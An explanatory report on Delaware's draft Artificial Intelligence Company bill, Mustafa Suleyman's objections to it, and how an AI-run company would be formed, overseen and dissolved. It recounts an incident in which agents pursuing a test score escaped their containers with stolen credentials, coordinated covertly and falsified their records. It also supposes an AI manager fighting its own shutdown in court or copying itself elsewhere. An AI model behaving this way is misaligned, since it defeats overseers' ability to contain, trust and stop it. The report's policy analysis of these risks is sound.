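# Mustafa Suleyman's criticism of Delaware's plan for companies run by AI

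## What is Delaware proposing, and where does the plan stand?

Delaware is considering a new kind of business entity, the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), in which an AI agent would run daily affairs in place of a person. The plan is still a draft bill, and no AIC exists. In November 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, called the plan deeply concerning and urged lawmakers to reconsider. James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the House Oversight Committee, had already written to Delaware's governor on 26 October to demand documents. He worries that the arrangement could protect owners and investors from liability for harm, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026).

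### Why one small state's company law matters

The founders of an American company can form it under any state's law, even if they don't live, work or sell anything there. The local news site Spotlight Delaware reports that more than 2 million companies have their legal home in Delaware, about two for every resident, and their taxes and fees supply roughly a third of the state's revenue. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, puts the number at nearly 2.3 million, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue.

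Courts in other states generally apply Delaware law to the internal affairs of a company formed in Delaware, wherever it does business. That law determines who may manage the company, what the managers owe the owners, and when an owner is liable for the company's debts. Delaware's 62-member legislature therefore writes rules for firms headquartered in California or Texas.

The June 2026 draft, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), would start AICs on a smaller scale by giving participants "limited access to the market in this State". The committee in charge could widen that access by signing agreements with other American or foreign regulators to let AICs operate in their territory.

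### Companies, agents and sandboxes

Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco, gives a rough idea of an AI-managed business. An AI agent called Luna decides what the shop stocks, what it charges and how it runs from day to day. Luna also hires the staff and posts monthly updates to the shop's blog. Quinn explains that the shop opened in April 2026 as an experiment to see how much of a retail business AI can manage on its own.

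An AI agent is software that makes decisions and takes actions toward set goals without routine human supervision. Sunita Chandrasekaran, a computer scientist at the University of Delaware, told Spotlight Delaware that a chatbot answers questions, while an agent is the "doer". The draft's definition also uses the word "routine", which means that an owner may check on the agent, but its ordinary decisions do not wait for human approval, so a mistake can take effect before anyone sees it. Kevin Bhimani, a software engineer on Chandrasekaran's team, gave examples of an agent emailing the wrong person, deleting a whole database, and hacking into systems to read data it was never meant to see.

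If Luna orders $5,000 worth of candles, the company behind the shop owes the supplier. Luna cannot owe anything, because software has no money of its own and no legal standing to make a contract for itself. The company can owe money because it has what lawyers call legal personality, which Luna lacks. This means the company can own property, make contracts, sue, and be sued in its own name, separately from its owners.

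An AIC would have legal personality too, but its AI agent would not. Under the draft, the AIC is an entity distinct from its owner, and the agent manages it much as a human manager would. No clause lets the agent own property or sue in its own right. Public discussion often blurs this distinction. The Next Web's headline *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* (2026) assigns the identity to the agent, and the plan's promoters, writing in Fortune (2026), proposed to give "an autonomous system a recognizable legal identity". The draft lends this reading some support because the word "person" includes an AI agent wherever it refers to the manager. That looks like a convenient way to reuse the ordinary phrases of company law for a manager who is not human.

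The AIC is modeled on the limited liability company (LLC), a common form for American businesses of every size. An LLC's owners, called members, do not personally owe its debts. If a member puts $50,000 into an LLC and it fails owing $200,000, the creditors can collect only what the LLC has left. The member loses the $50,000 but keeps personal assets such as a house. This protection, called the liability shield, does not cover an owner's own wrongdoing, and courts can set it aside when owners abuse it.

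John Mark Zeberkiewicz, a corporate lawyer at the Wilmington firm Richards, Layton & Finger, was the main drafter of the AIC bill. He told Spotlight Delaware that the liability shield would work "like any limited liability company", and that firms would apply for the chance to test an autonomous business behind it. The comparison is fair for unpaid bills. It fits less well when the company injures someone, because the victim can usually also sue the people running an ordinary LLC for their own carelessness, while an AI agent has no money to pay damages. The draft protects the owner only under certain conditions, chiefly that the AIC hold enough money for its business.

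All of this would happen inside a regulatory sandbox, a temporary, supervised programme in which approved firms test a product with some rules waived. Each applicant would list the state rules it wanted waived, and a Sandbox Committee of officials and appointees would decide. Criminal and consumer-protection law would still apply. It is not yet known which rules applicants will name. "We'll find out when people apply," said Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee behind the plan.

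Delaware would use a sandbox, which usually tests new products from ordinary companies, to test a new form of company. The draft therefore has two chapters, one that sets up the sandbox and a second called the Artificial Intelligence Company Act. Andon Market could not take part in its current form because it is a shop that sells to individuals, and an AIC in the sandbox could test its business only on other organisations.

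Several other states already recognise businesses that people govern through programs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers share. According to Quinn, Delaware's proposal differs in that an AI agent could be the company's legal manager.

### From a resolution to a draft bill

The plan began in the Delaware AI Commission, an advisory body that the state legislature created in 2024 by a unanimous vote in both houses. According to the Delaware Code's *Delaware Artificial Intelligence (AI) Commission*, its duties include recommending AI legislation. In 2025, the legislature passed House Joint Resolution 7, which directed the commission to work with the secretary of state's office on a framework for an AI sandbox. The resolution's main sponsor was the commission's chair, Representative Krista Griffith.

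Governor Matt Meyer's office announced on 23 July 2025 that he had signed the resolution. The announcement, *Delaware Launches Bold AI Sandbox Initiative* (Delaware Office of the Governor, 2025), described the sandbox as a testing ground for fields including healthcare, biotechnology and financial services, as well as corporate governance, and set January 2026 as the date for draft legislation. The resolution changed no rules by itself because, according to the announcement, a sandbox "requires actual legislation to become reality". The minority whips of both chambers, Senator Brian Pettyjohn and Representative Jeff Spiegelman, praised the initiative, but they were endorsing sandboxes in general, almost a year before the draft with its liability rules appeared.

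Two days later the commission approved the work and chose corporate governance, the rules for how companies are run, as the first field. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez, Delaware's secretary of state, told the meeting that an AI agent could perhaps raise money or buy companies, but probably could not start an LLC because of the "human touches" in the state's rules. On whether Delaware should let it, she said, "We have way more questions than any kind of answer," according to Government Technology's *Delaware AI Commission Approves Creating Agentic AI Sandbox*. Under the eventual draft, the owner, not the agent, must sign and file the certificate that creates an AIC, and the agent takes over the management afterwards.

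The commission gave the drafting to a new Sandbox Subcommittee under Callahan, a former technology entrepreneur, while Patibanda-Sanchez formed a separate group to look into possible structures. At the end of the year they had ideas but no bill. The Delaware AI Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), dated 22 December, said the subcommittee would turn those ideas into potential legislation "in coming weeks". The draft that became public is dated 2 June 2026, about five months after the governor's deadline.

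In between, in April 2026, the billionaire investor Mark Cuban posted on the social network X that some American state should let anyone form a company using only an AI agent and a stablecoin. A stablecoin is a digital currency whose issuer aims to keep its value steady against ordinary money. Meyer replied "On it!" and linked to Delaware's sandbox initiative. The resolution was already nine months old, so the plan did not originate with Cuban's post. Spotlight Delaware could not establish whether any large company or lobbying group had asked for the sandbox. The draft is much stricter than Cuban's idea. Only applicants approved by the Sandbox Committee could form an AIC, and they would have to fund it at the outset with cash or securities that convert readily to cash. The definition of cash covers money, currency and bank balances but does not mention stablecoins.

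The June draft is 36 pages long. "Anything that a company can do, the AIC can do as a company," Zeberkiewicz said. An AIC could sell coding services, for example, or sign contracts. The draft rules out only one lawful business, banking. When a reporter asked whether an AIC might operate a small nuclear power plant, Zeberkiewicz said "fair enough" but added that he did not believe a company would do that. The draft's safeguard is the Sandbox Committee, which could reject such an application.

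The plan drew national attention in July, when Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) made the case for it in a Fortune article, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*. John Nay is the founder and chief executive of Norm Ai, a startup that sells AI compliance software and is building the framework with the state. The day after the article appeared, The Next Web cautioned that the case for the AIC was coming from the official who would run the programme and the founder of a firm that had helped to design it.

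Comer made the first challenge from Washington in a letter to Meyer dated 26 October, asking for details of safety assessments and of industry's part in the plan. Meyer's office said it was reviewing the letter.

Suleyman's criticism followed in November. At the start of the month, he had argued on X that building conscious AI would be reckless. He believes that AI should not be entitled to rights, according to News Radio 1450 WILM's *Microsoft AI CEO Warns Against Conscious AI Development* (2026).

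### The bill's status and timetable

Quinn reported that nobody had introduced the bill in the General Assembly as of 19 November 2026, and the article still linked to the June draft. In that draft, the line for a sponsor's name is blank, several dates are bracketed placeholders, and the secretary of state is to set the minimum amount of money an AIC must hold later.

Representative Cyndie Romer, who sits on the Sandbox Subcommittee, told Spotlight Delaware that the legislature would not take up the proposal until 2027. The draft's first page is labeled for the 153rd General Assembly, which sat in 2025 and 2026, but a bill introduced in 2027 will go to the newly elected 154th.

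The bill needs the votes of at least 25 of Delaware's 41 representatives and 13 of its 21 senators. Every AIC would pay the state $1,000 a year, and Delaware's constitution requires three-fifths of the elected members of each house to approve a tax or licence fee.

Under the Delaware General Assembly draft, the programme would begin within six months of enactment, or sooner if the secretary of state's office gives notice, and the sandbox would last 30 months from that point. Each test could last at most 24 months. The Act itself would expire 36 months after enactment. If Meyer signed the bill on 30 June 2027, for instance, the programme would have to open by the end of December 2027, and the law would lapse at the end of June 2030.

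Congress might act before any of this happens. TechSpot reported that Comer has warned his investigation could lead to federal legislation restricting state AI initiatives.

Patibanda-Sanchez wants AICs to be able to continue past the expiry date, under permanent Delaware law, if the tests go well. "We want to be able to exit the AIC Act out of the sandbox," she told the AI Commission in June. Under the draft, the General Assembly would have to vote again to extend the Act or replace it.

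## What did Suleyman say, and what is his argument?

In November, Suleyman called the Delaware plan deeply concerning and urged lawmakers to reconsider it. The exact day, the setting and his full wording are unconfirmed. His known remarks do not show what troubles him most. It could be the AI manager, the protection for owners, or the promoters' talk of giving software a legal identity.

His other writing suggests some likely reasons for his criticism. Suleyman, who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind before running Microsoft AI, has repeatedly argued against treating AI systems as beings with rights. Those arguments concern AI in general, so applying them to an AIC is an inference.

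### His case against rights for AI

Suleyman (2026) argues in *A warning about ‘model welfare’*, published on 16 September, that AI systems are not conscious, feel nothing and have no preferences of their own. He calls them "internally hollow", says they exist to follow instructions and reach goals that humans set, and wants them to stay that way. "Model welfare" is the idea that an AI system's interests might matter morally, so its developer should take some care over how people treat it.

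The essay is mainly about Anthropic, which trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. In it, Anthropic writes that it is not sure whether Claude is a "moral patient", meaning a being whose interests count morally, and that the question is serious enough to call for caution. Suleyman finds this circular because Anthropic trains Claude to express uncertainty about its own moral status, and people then take Claude's statements as a hint that it may have an inner life.

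He also objects to the way Anthropic encourages Claude to take on human-like qualities. When the company retired Claude Opus 3 in February 2026, it held a "retirement interview" and set up a blog for the model's reflections. Suleyman thinks consciousness is very likely biological, because it probably evolved to help living things survive, and a language model has no body to keep alive, though he concedes that the science is not settled.

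Suleyman's argument about control is the part of his essay most relevant to Delaware. He expects that an AI more capable than all of humanity would be harder to control than anything people have faced. If that AI also believed that it was conscious and had rights, he writes, control "may well be impossible". The Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *AI는 인간 아냐"...MS AI수장, 앤트로픽 '클로드 헌법' 비판*, explains Suleyman's concern that an AI might resist an order to shut down if it judged its rights or welfare to be under attack.

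정 also describes Microsoft's alternative, a code of conduct for AI that the company had recently published. The code puts humans before AI and rejects giving AI independent rights or a legal status like that of people or companies. It is company policy and doesn't bind any legislature, but because it mentions companies, it is more relevant to the Delaware plan than anything in the debate about feelings.

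Suleyman returned to the subject in a long post on X, which the Chinese outlet Huxiu's *微软AI负责人警告* (2026) dates to 1 November. According to News Radio 1450 WILM, he wrote that developers have no right to create a new conscious species, because the eight billion people on Earth have not agreed to the experiment. He feared that a conscious AI would put its own needs first and compete with people for computing power and energy. He argued against building a system that people might be unable to control.

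However, Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*, reported on 8 November that Suleyman would consider rights for AI models if he saw evidence that they were conscious. In the X post, he had asked developers to publish any such evidence at once so that society could decide what to do.

At a Fortune conference in San Francisco on 7 December, Suleyman offered a working definition of consciousness as the ability to suffer. He added that suffering requires a biological pain network, according to *No, you can't make Claude or ChatGPT 'suffer'* (Lichtenberg, 2026). When the interviewer, Jeremy Kahn, brought up research showing that models can form internal patterns that work something like pain, Suleyman replied that these patterns have no counterpart in biology. By his test, a program running on ordinary computer chips could never count as conscious, whatever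 researchers found inside it.

### Applying the argument to Delaware

Taken together, his views suggest the following argument. AI systems are not conscious, so nobody owes them legal standing for their own sake, and giving it to them would make them harder to control. An AIC gives an AI agent something close to legal standing, and the company around the agent makes the agent harder to stop. Delaware should therefore reconsider its plan.

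Suleyman's worry grows as AI agents improve, so it does not depend on AI managing companies badly. He told the Fortune audience that models would exceed human performance on many, if not most, digital office tasks by 2028 at the latest. According to Lichtenberg, he also expects them to become "decision makers with great judgment and taste".

That makes it harder for a trial to settle the matter. Spotlight Delaware reports that supporters want the sandbox to give lawmakers data for writing later rules. A two-year test could show whether an agent pays its suppliers on time and keeps honest accounts, but it could show much less about whether people would keep control of a far more capable agent in 2030.

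### Does it matter whether AI is conscious?

The claim that AI is not conscious does little to support an objection to AICs, because legal personality has never depended on feelings. An LLC cannot suffer, yet the law lets it own a warehouse and sue a customer because this is convenient for owners, suppliers and courts. If Suleyman is right that AI feels nothing, nobody wrongs an AI agent by denying it legal status, but a state could still be right to let one manage a company.

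Delaware could accept everything Suleyman says about consciousness and still go ahead with the plan, because Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez justified it as a legal structure for a technology they believe is coming anyway, not as a way to benefit AI. Even if someone proved that an AI agent was conscious, an AIC would protect it poorly, because the agent would own nothing and the member could dissolve the business.

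Suleyman's better argument is about what people come to believe about AI. In an earlier essay, he warned that people who think AI can suffer, or has a right not to be shut down, may demand legal protection for it, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO Warns That Treating Models as Conscious Is ‘Dangerous’*. He expected this to divide them from people who reject the idea. Someone who deals with an AI manager every week might well start to think of it as a colleague. Luna, the agent at Andon Market, already has a name, a staff and a shop blog.

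This is a reasonable worry about a future with thousands of AI-run companies. The sandbox would start small, and its AICs would deal only with other organisations. Officials' descriptions of the plan may influence the public more than the companies do, at least at first.

### Does an AI manager have legal personality?

Under the June draft, only the company, not its agent, has legal personality. Suppose an AIC sells translations, and its agent makes a $20,000 contract with a publisher that then refuses to pay. The AIC can sue the publisher, and any money it wins goes into the AIC's account and belongs to the AIC, not the agent. If the member later dissolves the AIC, whatever remains after its debts are paid goes to the member, as in an ordinary LLC.

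A human manager could demand unpaid wages, resign, or sue the company for breaking an employment contract. The draft gives an AI agent the manager's job without the right to do any of these things on its own behalf.

The best evidence for Suleyman's view is that the draft uses the word "person" for an AI agent that serves as manager. The definition covers the agent only in that role, so it does not make the agent a person who could inherit a house or bring a claim for its own benefit.

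The wording still carries some risk. A lawyer in a later case could cite it as a sign that Delaware already regards AI agents as persons, and another state might copy the phrase without the limit. The General Assembly could rule out that reading in the final text with almost no effect on the plan.

A Delaware act effective 23 April 2026 bars nonhuman entities, including AI agents, from holding a licence as a nurse or physician or using those titles, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The AIC draft appeared less than six weeks later. The act and the draft are consistent if lawmakers think of an AI agent as a tool that a company may use, rather than as a member of a profession.

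The draft also seems compatible with Microsoft's code, at least as 정 reports it. The code rejects giving AI a status like a company's, but an AIC is a company, and the AI only manages it. The promoters' phrase about giving an autonomous system a legal identity is much closer to what the code rejects than the draft is. If that phrase is what alarmed Suleyman, he was objecting to something the bill would not do.

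Suleyman could accept all of this and still object, because an agent that manages a company can use the company's legal powers without holding them itself. It can spend the company's money, sign in the company's name and hire people to carry out the agent's plans. Someone worried about control would care more about what the agent can do with the money than about who legally owns it. Suleyman's essay warns against building AI that expects "independent agency", and an agent that runs a company without routine human approval has considerable agency.

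That objection is serious, but it applies equally to an ordinary company whose human managers let an agent make all the decisions and sign whatever it produces, so it is no longer about legal personality. Suleyman would then need to explain why Delaware's plan is worse than this informal arrangement, which has no oversight committee.

### Would legal standing make AI harder to control?

Suleyman argues that the danger begins when a developer trains a model on text about its possible rights, and the model then acts as if it had them. Delaware's bill does not involve training models. Future models may well learn from text about AICs, including headlines about AI agents with legal identities, but that is a much weaker influence than a document a developer writes specifically to shape a model's behaviour.

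His main example is a recent security incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. As Suleyman tells it, about 1,200 AI agents were assigned to get the highest possible score on a test. Each was supposed to work in its own sealed container, but the agents built a hidden message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on it. They used a previously unknown software flaw and stolen passwords or keys to reach the open internet, and they falsified their records to hide what they had done.

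Suleyman asks readers to imagine the same agents believing that humans were violating their rights. Such a belief could plausibly make them more dangerous, but the incident is not evidence that it would make them break out of their limits more often, because by his own account these agents were only trying to score well on a test. The incident is strong evidence that capable agents can break out in pursuit of an ordinary goal.

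For Delaware, the ordinary goal is the more worrying part. An AIC's agent would also have a target, such as profit or sales, and would spend real money pursuing it. An ordinary goal could also lead to the competition for resources that Suleyman fears from conscious AI. A successful AIC might buy as much computing power and electricity as it could afford, just because that was good for business. His evidence supports a worry about AI-run companies, but for a different reason from the one he emphasises.

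Anthropic's position is also more modest than a demand for rights. Lichtenberg notes that the company says it let two Claude models end conversations in its consumer chat apps in rare, extreme cases of persistent abuse. Suleyman thinks even this reasoning is risky, because a model that first considers how it feels about a situation would be much harder to control. But an AIC does not require such an agent, and a member could choose one whose developer had trained it exactly as Suleyman recommends.

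Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez are more hopeful about what law can do. They wrote in Fortune that democratically made law is "the ultimate source of AI alignment", where alignment means the effort to make AI systems act on human goals and values. They think legislators and courts turn those values into instructions that an AI agent can read.

An agent that can read a law may still break it. Breaking into other people's computers was illegal long before the Hugging Face incident. Human managers obey the law partly because they fear losing money, a career or their freedom, and an AI agent has none of these to lose. Penalties therefore have to deter the people around it, above all the owner, whose losses the AIC would normally limit.

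### Does a company make an agent harder to stop?

Stopping a business is a separate task from stopping the software that runs it. Registration makes the business easier to stop, because a registered company has a name, a known owner and money that a court can reach. Its member may dissolve it, the Sandbox Committee oversees it, and each test has to end within 24 months. A court has almost nothing to act on when somebody runs an agent anonymously and the agent pays its bills in digital currency.

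Delaware and Norm Ai's best available reply is one they made in July, four months before Suleyman's remark. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote in Fortune that if the United States does not offer AI agents an accountable home, their activity will move offshore and onto anonymous systems "beyond the reach of any court". No direct answer to Suleyman from either Delaware or Norm Ai has surfaced.

The reply is incomplete because people who want to escape the courts are unlikely to apply to a state committee and accept its supervision. The sandbox would mostly attract firms willing to follow rules, and many would otherwise use agents inside ordinary companies, with humans formally in charge. For those firms, the fair comparison is with an ordinary Delaware LLC, where a court can also find the owner and the money.

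Company status could also make a shutdown harder. A state generally cannot close a company or take its property without some legal process. A company may defend itself in court, and its manager normally decides when to do so. An AI manager might therefore use the company's money to hire lawyers and fight an order that would end its own role. An agent instructed to protect the business could make that decision even without feelings or a wish to survive.

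The member could overrule the agent by dissolving the AIC, but a member who is making money may not want to. Other people may also come to depend on the company. If an AIC handled the payroll for 300 firms, shutting it down could leave thousands of workers without wages, so officials would hesitate even if they had good reason to act. Human-run companies create the same problem, but it would be worse with an AI manager if nobody at the company knew how to take over.

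Dissolving the company would not delete the software either. Other customers might be running the same model, and an agent that had copied itself to another machine could keep running there. Company law doesn't cause or solve this problem, but it could make it somewhat worse, because an agent with a lawful bank account can rent servers openly, whereas the agents in the Hugging Face incident had to use stolen credentials.

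Suleyman's worry is therefore fairly weak as an objection to the trial itself, because applicants must be approved and the trial has a fixed end date. Having a company makes a well-behaved agent easier to stop, but it gives a badly behaved one money and legal tools. That danger would matter much more if AICs became permanent and numerous. Patibanda-Sanchez hopes they will outlast the sandbox, so lawmakers have a reason to consider what would follow the trial before they vote on it.

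### Microsoft's own interest

Microsoft sells AI agents to businesses, so Suleyman has a stake in how the law treats them. Okemwa (2026) reported in *You need to give them identities* that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argued in June 2026 that companies should treat agents more like human employees and give them identities. This is compatible with Suleyman's position, because an employer can give an agent a login and a list of permissions without giving it any legal rights.

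Microsoft would probably gain from AICs, because each would need an agent and a lot of computing power, and Microsoft sells both. Suleyman is arguing against a possible new market for his employer, which makes his objection to the Delaware plan somewhat more credible.

His wider campaign against AI rights fits the company's interests much better. Microsoft can copy, change, sell or delete the models it owns, and rights for AI could restrict all of this. The campaign is also aimed at a competitor, Anthropic. He again criticised its concern for its models' welfare in an interview on the Forward Future podcast, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings* (2026). These interests are a reason to judge his argument about rights on its evidence rather than his standing in the industry, though they don't make him wrong.

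Delaware's draft gives the agent no rights against anyone, so it does not threaten Microsoft's ownership of its models. Microsoft might instead be cautious because of the risk of lawsuits. If an AIC injured somebody and then ran out of money, the victim's lawyers would probably look for a richer defendant, and the firm that supplied the agent would be an obvious choice. Suleyman is not known to have raised this point.

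## How would an AI-run company work, and what would humans still do?

Under the June draft, people would create an AIC, fund it, answer to the state for it and close it down. An AI agent would run the business and could make daily decisions without human approval. No later version has become public, and lawmakers could still change any of the details.

Suppose the two founders of Mendwell LLC, an invented small Delaware company, want an AI agent to run a software-repair service for businesses. Customers would send in faulty programs, and the agent would quote a price, fix the fault, collect the money and decide how much to spend on advertising and computing power. Suppose also that Governor Meyer signs the bill on 30 June 2027 and the programme opens at the end of December.

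### Applying to the sandbox

Mendwell applies on 3 January 2028. The founders could not apply in their own names, because applicants must be entities, and the Delaware General Assembly draft excludes individuals from that term. The draft's second chapter does allow an individual to own an AIC, so that chapter may be intended for permanent use. Individuals can easily meet the sandbox's entity requirement by forming an LLC first. But the requirement means that a company or a similar body, such as a trust, would own every AIC in the sandbox, which puts the people behind that owner one step further from the agent's decisions.

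In its application, Mendwell has to explain how the service would benefit the public, what could go wrong for customers and everyone else, and how it would protect customers' data. It must disclose any criminal convictions, court judgments and official investigations involving the firm or its key staff. It also names a person as its contact, shows that it has enough money, and submits plans for ending the test on schedule, early, or in an emergency.

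Mendwell must also swear that it has the technical and operational ability to terminate the agent, which is the closest thing in the draft to an off switch. But no clause requires Mendwell to show that the switch works, and nobody has to test the agent before it starts trading. The draft also doesn't require the form to ask for a technical description of the agent. The Sandbox Committee could ask for all of this, because it may request more information and attach conditions to its approval.

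The secretary of state, or someone the secretary chooses, would serve as Sandbox Administrator and handle the paperwork. The Administrator has 10 business days to check the application, consult every state agency whose rules it affects, and recommend a decision. The committee must then decide within 30 calendar days of the filing. For Mendwell, these deadlines are 18 January and 2 February. The committee may extend its deadline once by up to 30 days, or agree with the applicant on an extension of up to 60.

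Ten business days may be enough to assess a software-repair service, but they would give a health or environmental agency very little time to assess a business that nobody has tried to automate before.

The committee has to determine whether the application shows that Mendwell understands what it is testing and has a sufficient plan to test, monitor, assess and terminate the service while protecting counterparties if the test fails. Mendwell must also describe the risks to the public, but the draft sets no limit on how large they may be. Suppose the agent's repair left a security hole in a program for clinics, and hackers used it to steal patients' records. The clinics' software supplier is a counterparty, but the patients are not, so the committee would not have to find that Mendwell's plan protected the patients. It could still reject the application because of the risk to them, since nothing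 requires it to approve any applicant.

### Who sits on the committee?

The committee would have ten voting members. Four would hold their seats because of their jobs: the secretary of state, the attorney general, the chief justice of the Delaware Supreme Court and the chair of the AI Commission. The governor would appoint two Delaware lawyers and two people with experience in developing or using AI. The secretary of state would appoint the last two, who would need no particular qualifications. Four legislators, one from each party in each chamber, would take part without a vote.

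Any official decision needs six votes. Since Delaware's governor also appoints the secretary of state, the two would together control seven votes. An application could therefore succeed even if the attorney general, the chief justice and the chair of the AI Commission all opposed it. The six appointed members would also find it hard to resist, because whoever appointed them could remove them at any time.

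The secretary of state would have more influence than anyone else. The secretary chairs the committee, runs the programme as Administrator, decides how much money an AIC must hold, and can issue emergency rules that last 60 days without the committee's agreement. The current secretary, Patibanda-Sanchez, also made the public case for AICs with Nay in Fortune. That doesn't mean she will supervise them badly, but the draft gives nobody else on the committee comparable power to correct the secretary's mistakes.

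The chief justice's seat creates a different problem, a potential conflict of interest. The Court of Chancery would hear disputes over AICs' transactions, and the Delaware Supreme Court hears appeals from that court. A chief justice who had voted to admit Mendwell might later have to withdraw from a case about its AIC. The draft permits the chief justice to send a designee to the committee, which would reduce the conflict but not remove it.

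### Which state rules could Delaware waive?

Mendwell has to list every state rule it wants waived. The committee may waive only rules on that list, and its approval order must name each one. Suppose a state licence form has a line for a human manager's name, and Mendwell wants permission to leave it blank. The agency that enforces the licensing rule has to agree. If it does not, neither the Administrator nor the committee can overrule it, so, read literally, no reply from the agency would count as a refusal.

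This veto is one of the strongest safeguards in the draft. If an AIC wanted to handle industrial waste, the environmental regulator could keep its permit rules in force even if all ten committee members disagreed. The veto covers only rules that an agency administers or enforces, though. No agency does this for much of contract and property law, so the committee alone would decide whether to waive those parts.

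The waiver clause also seems to be worded wrongly. It exempts the "eligible sandbox applicant", which is Mendwell, but the AIC would be doing business. The drafters presumably meant to cover both, and the General Assembly would need to say so.

### Setting up the company

The committee approves Mendwell on 2 February 2028. Mendwell then signs a short certificate of formation under penalty of perjury and files it as a public document. The certificate names the AIC and its owner, describes the purpose of the business and states that an AI agent manages the company. Mendwell calls the new company Patchline AIC, because the name must include "AIC" or the full phrase. The name may not include "bank" or "trust", and an AIC may not engage in banking.

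The certificate also names a registered agent, a firm that accepts legal papers on a company's behalf in Delaware. The agent must already serve more than 50 entities that are not AICs, and a living person must generally be present at its office during business hours. Someone who wants to sue Patchline would therefore have a physical office where they could deliver the papers.

Once Mendwell has put in the required cash and formed Patchline, the Administrator issues a registration number. If that happens on 15 February 2028, the test must end by 15 February 2030.

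Mendwell also needs an operating agreement, the company's internal rulebook, which must summarise the agent's structure, abilities and training. Mendwell may change any of these, and must update the summary only if the change would make it inaccurate. No clause requires the committee to approve a new model. Developers release new models every few months, so a two-year test would probably involve several. The agent running Patchline in 2030 could be far more capable than the one in the application. The Administrator may step in if an AIC's activity goes beyond the approved application, but it is unclear whether a change of model would count.

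### Running the business

Patchline's agent now takes over. Before dealing with a customer, Patchline must disclose the following:

- Mendwell's name and contact details
- the registration number
- the sandbox's authorisation and the liability protections that come with it
- the fact that Delaware does not endorse the service
- the date when the test should end, and the possibility that it may stop sooner
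- where to send complaints
- the rule that any dispute must go to the Court of Chancery

The list doesn't include a plain statement that an AI agent is running the company, although Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that counterparties would know they were dealing with "a temporary, autonomous entity". The letters "AIC" in the company's name are a clue, and the public certificate includes an explicit statement, but a busy customer who has never heard of AICs could miss both. The committee could fix this without changing the bill, because it can require additional disclosures.

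Taken literally, the rule that Patchline may serve only other entities excludes consumers and any self-employed designer who has never formed a company. Luna hires shop staff at Andon Market, but employees are individuals, so it is unclear whether Patchline could do the same. If the rule covers hiring, Patchline could not employ anyone directly, although it could probably use a staffing company. If it doesn't, Patchline could hire a hundred people, none of whom would be entitled to the disclosures that customers receive.

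The agent must document every action it takes in a signed record, which it can sign electronically without human involvement. The rule has no minimum amount, so even a $5 purchase needs a record. Mendwell must keep the test's business records, including the agent's inputs and outputs, for at least two years after leaving the sandbox. These records are more complete than those most human managers leave, and they could make it much easier to find out why something went wrong.

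However, nobody has to read these records regularly. The agent also writes the record of its own actions, which is a weakness given that the agents in Suleyman's Hugging Face example falsified their records. The stored inputs and outputs could expose a false entry if Mendwell collects them in a way the agent cannot alter, but the draft does not require this.

Mendwell itself must promptly tell the Administrator about data breaches and any "adverse event", a term the committee still has to define. It must also submit periodic reports and hand over any record the Administrator requests. If the service fails before the test is over, Mendwell must report what it did to make sure counterparties suffered no harm.

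### Who can sue for the company?

If a customer refused to pay Patchline's $8,000 invoice, the company's AI agent might be able to sue. Zeberkiewicz, the main drafter of the Delaware bill, told Spotlight Delaware that agents might even file and defend lawsuits. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez wrote that an AIC could sue "at the agent's direction". WHYY's *Legal experts question who’s liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* reported in September 2026 that the agent would be able to file lawsuits.

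The draft gives the agent less power than this. Under section 81-702, only the member may start and maintain a lawsuit in the AIC's name. The agent could send reminders, offer the customer a discount and collect evidence, but Mendwell would have to decide whether to sue. The promoters may have meant that the agent would prepare every case and the owner would then approve it. If they meant that the agent could sue on its own, either their description or the bill needs to change.

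The rule applies to bringing cases and does not mention defending them. Since the agent manages the business, it could presumably direct Patchline's defence if a customer sued or if the state asked a court to dissolve the company. An agent could therefore use company money to resist a shutdown in court, as Suleyman might fear, but it could not file a case to prevent one.

### How would an AIC close?

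Mendwell has to notify the Administrator that it is leaving the sandbox by 16 January 2030, at least 30 days before the test ends. It then appears to have until 16 April, 60 days after the end date, to stop offering the service. If it forgets to give notice, it must stop on the end date, 15 February. If Patchline still owes customers work when the service stops, such as the last six months of a maintenance contract, Mendwell has to do the work itself or find someone else to do it.

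Mendwell may dissolve Patchline at any time and for any reason, but must then wind it up by collecting what Patchline is owed and settling its debts. The draft does not expressly require an AIC to dissolve when its test ends on schedule, but an AIC would have little reason to continue once it is no longer allowed to offer its service.

An AIC also dissolves automatically when it has no member. If Mendwell went bankrupt because of some unrelated business, it would stop being Patchline's member, and Patchline would have to close even if it was profitable. Mendwell's legal representative may then wind up Patchline but doesn't have to. The Court of Chancery could appoint a receiver, an outsider who takes charge of a company's affairs, but somebody would first have to notice the problem and go to court.

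The state can also end a test early. A creditor, the secretary of state or the attorney general may ask the Court of Chancery to dissolve an AIC for causes such as unlawful activity, too little money, business outside its stated purpose, or 30 days without an AI agent. The court may choose a milder remedy instead.

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez described officials asking the court to dissolve an AIC, but under the draft the Administrator could order the dissolution directly, which is much faster. The Administrator would need only reasonable grounds to believe that Mendwell is breaking the law or is about to, or a belief that it is harming the interests of Delaware or its residents. The Administrator could also suspend the test immediately, and Mendwell could appeal only to the committee, which the secretary of state chairs.

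The state would normally have to go to court to close an ordinary LLC against its owners' wishes. Under the bill, an official could order Patchline to stop on the same day that its agent began breaking into other companies' computers. This power is probably the most reassuring part of the bill for anyone who shares Suleyman's concern about control. But someone would first have to notice the break-in, and the order would work only as well as Mendwell's off switch.

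The programme lasts 30 months from the day it opens, and the Act lasts 36 months from the day it becomes law, so in this example both end on 30 June 2030. A firm would have to register within the programme's first six months to get a full 24-month test.

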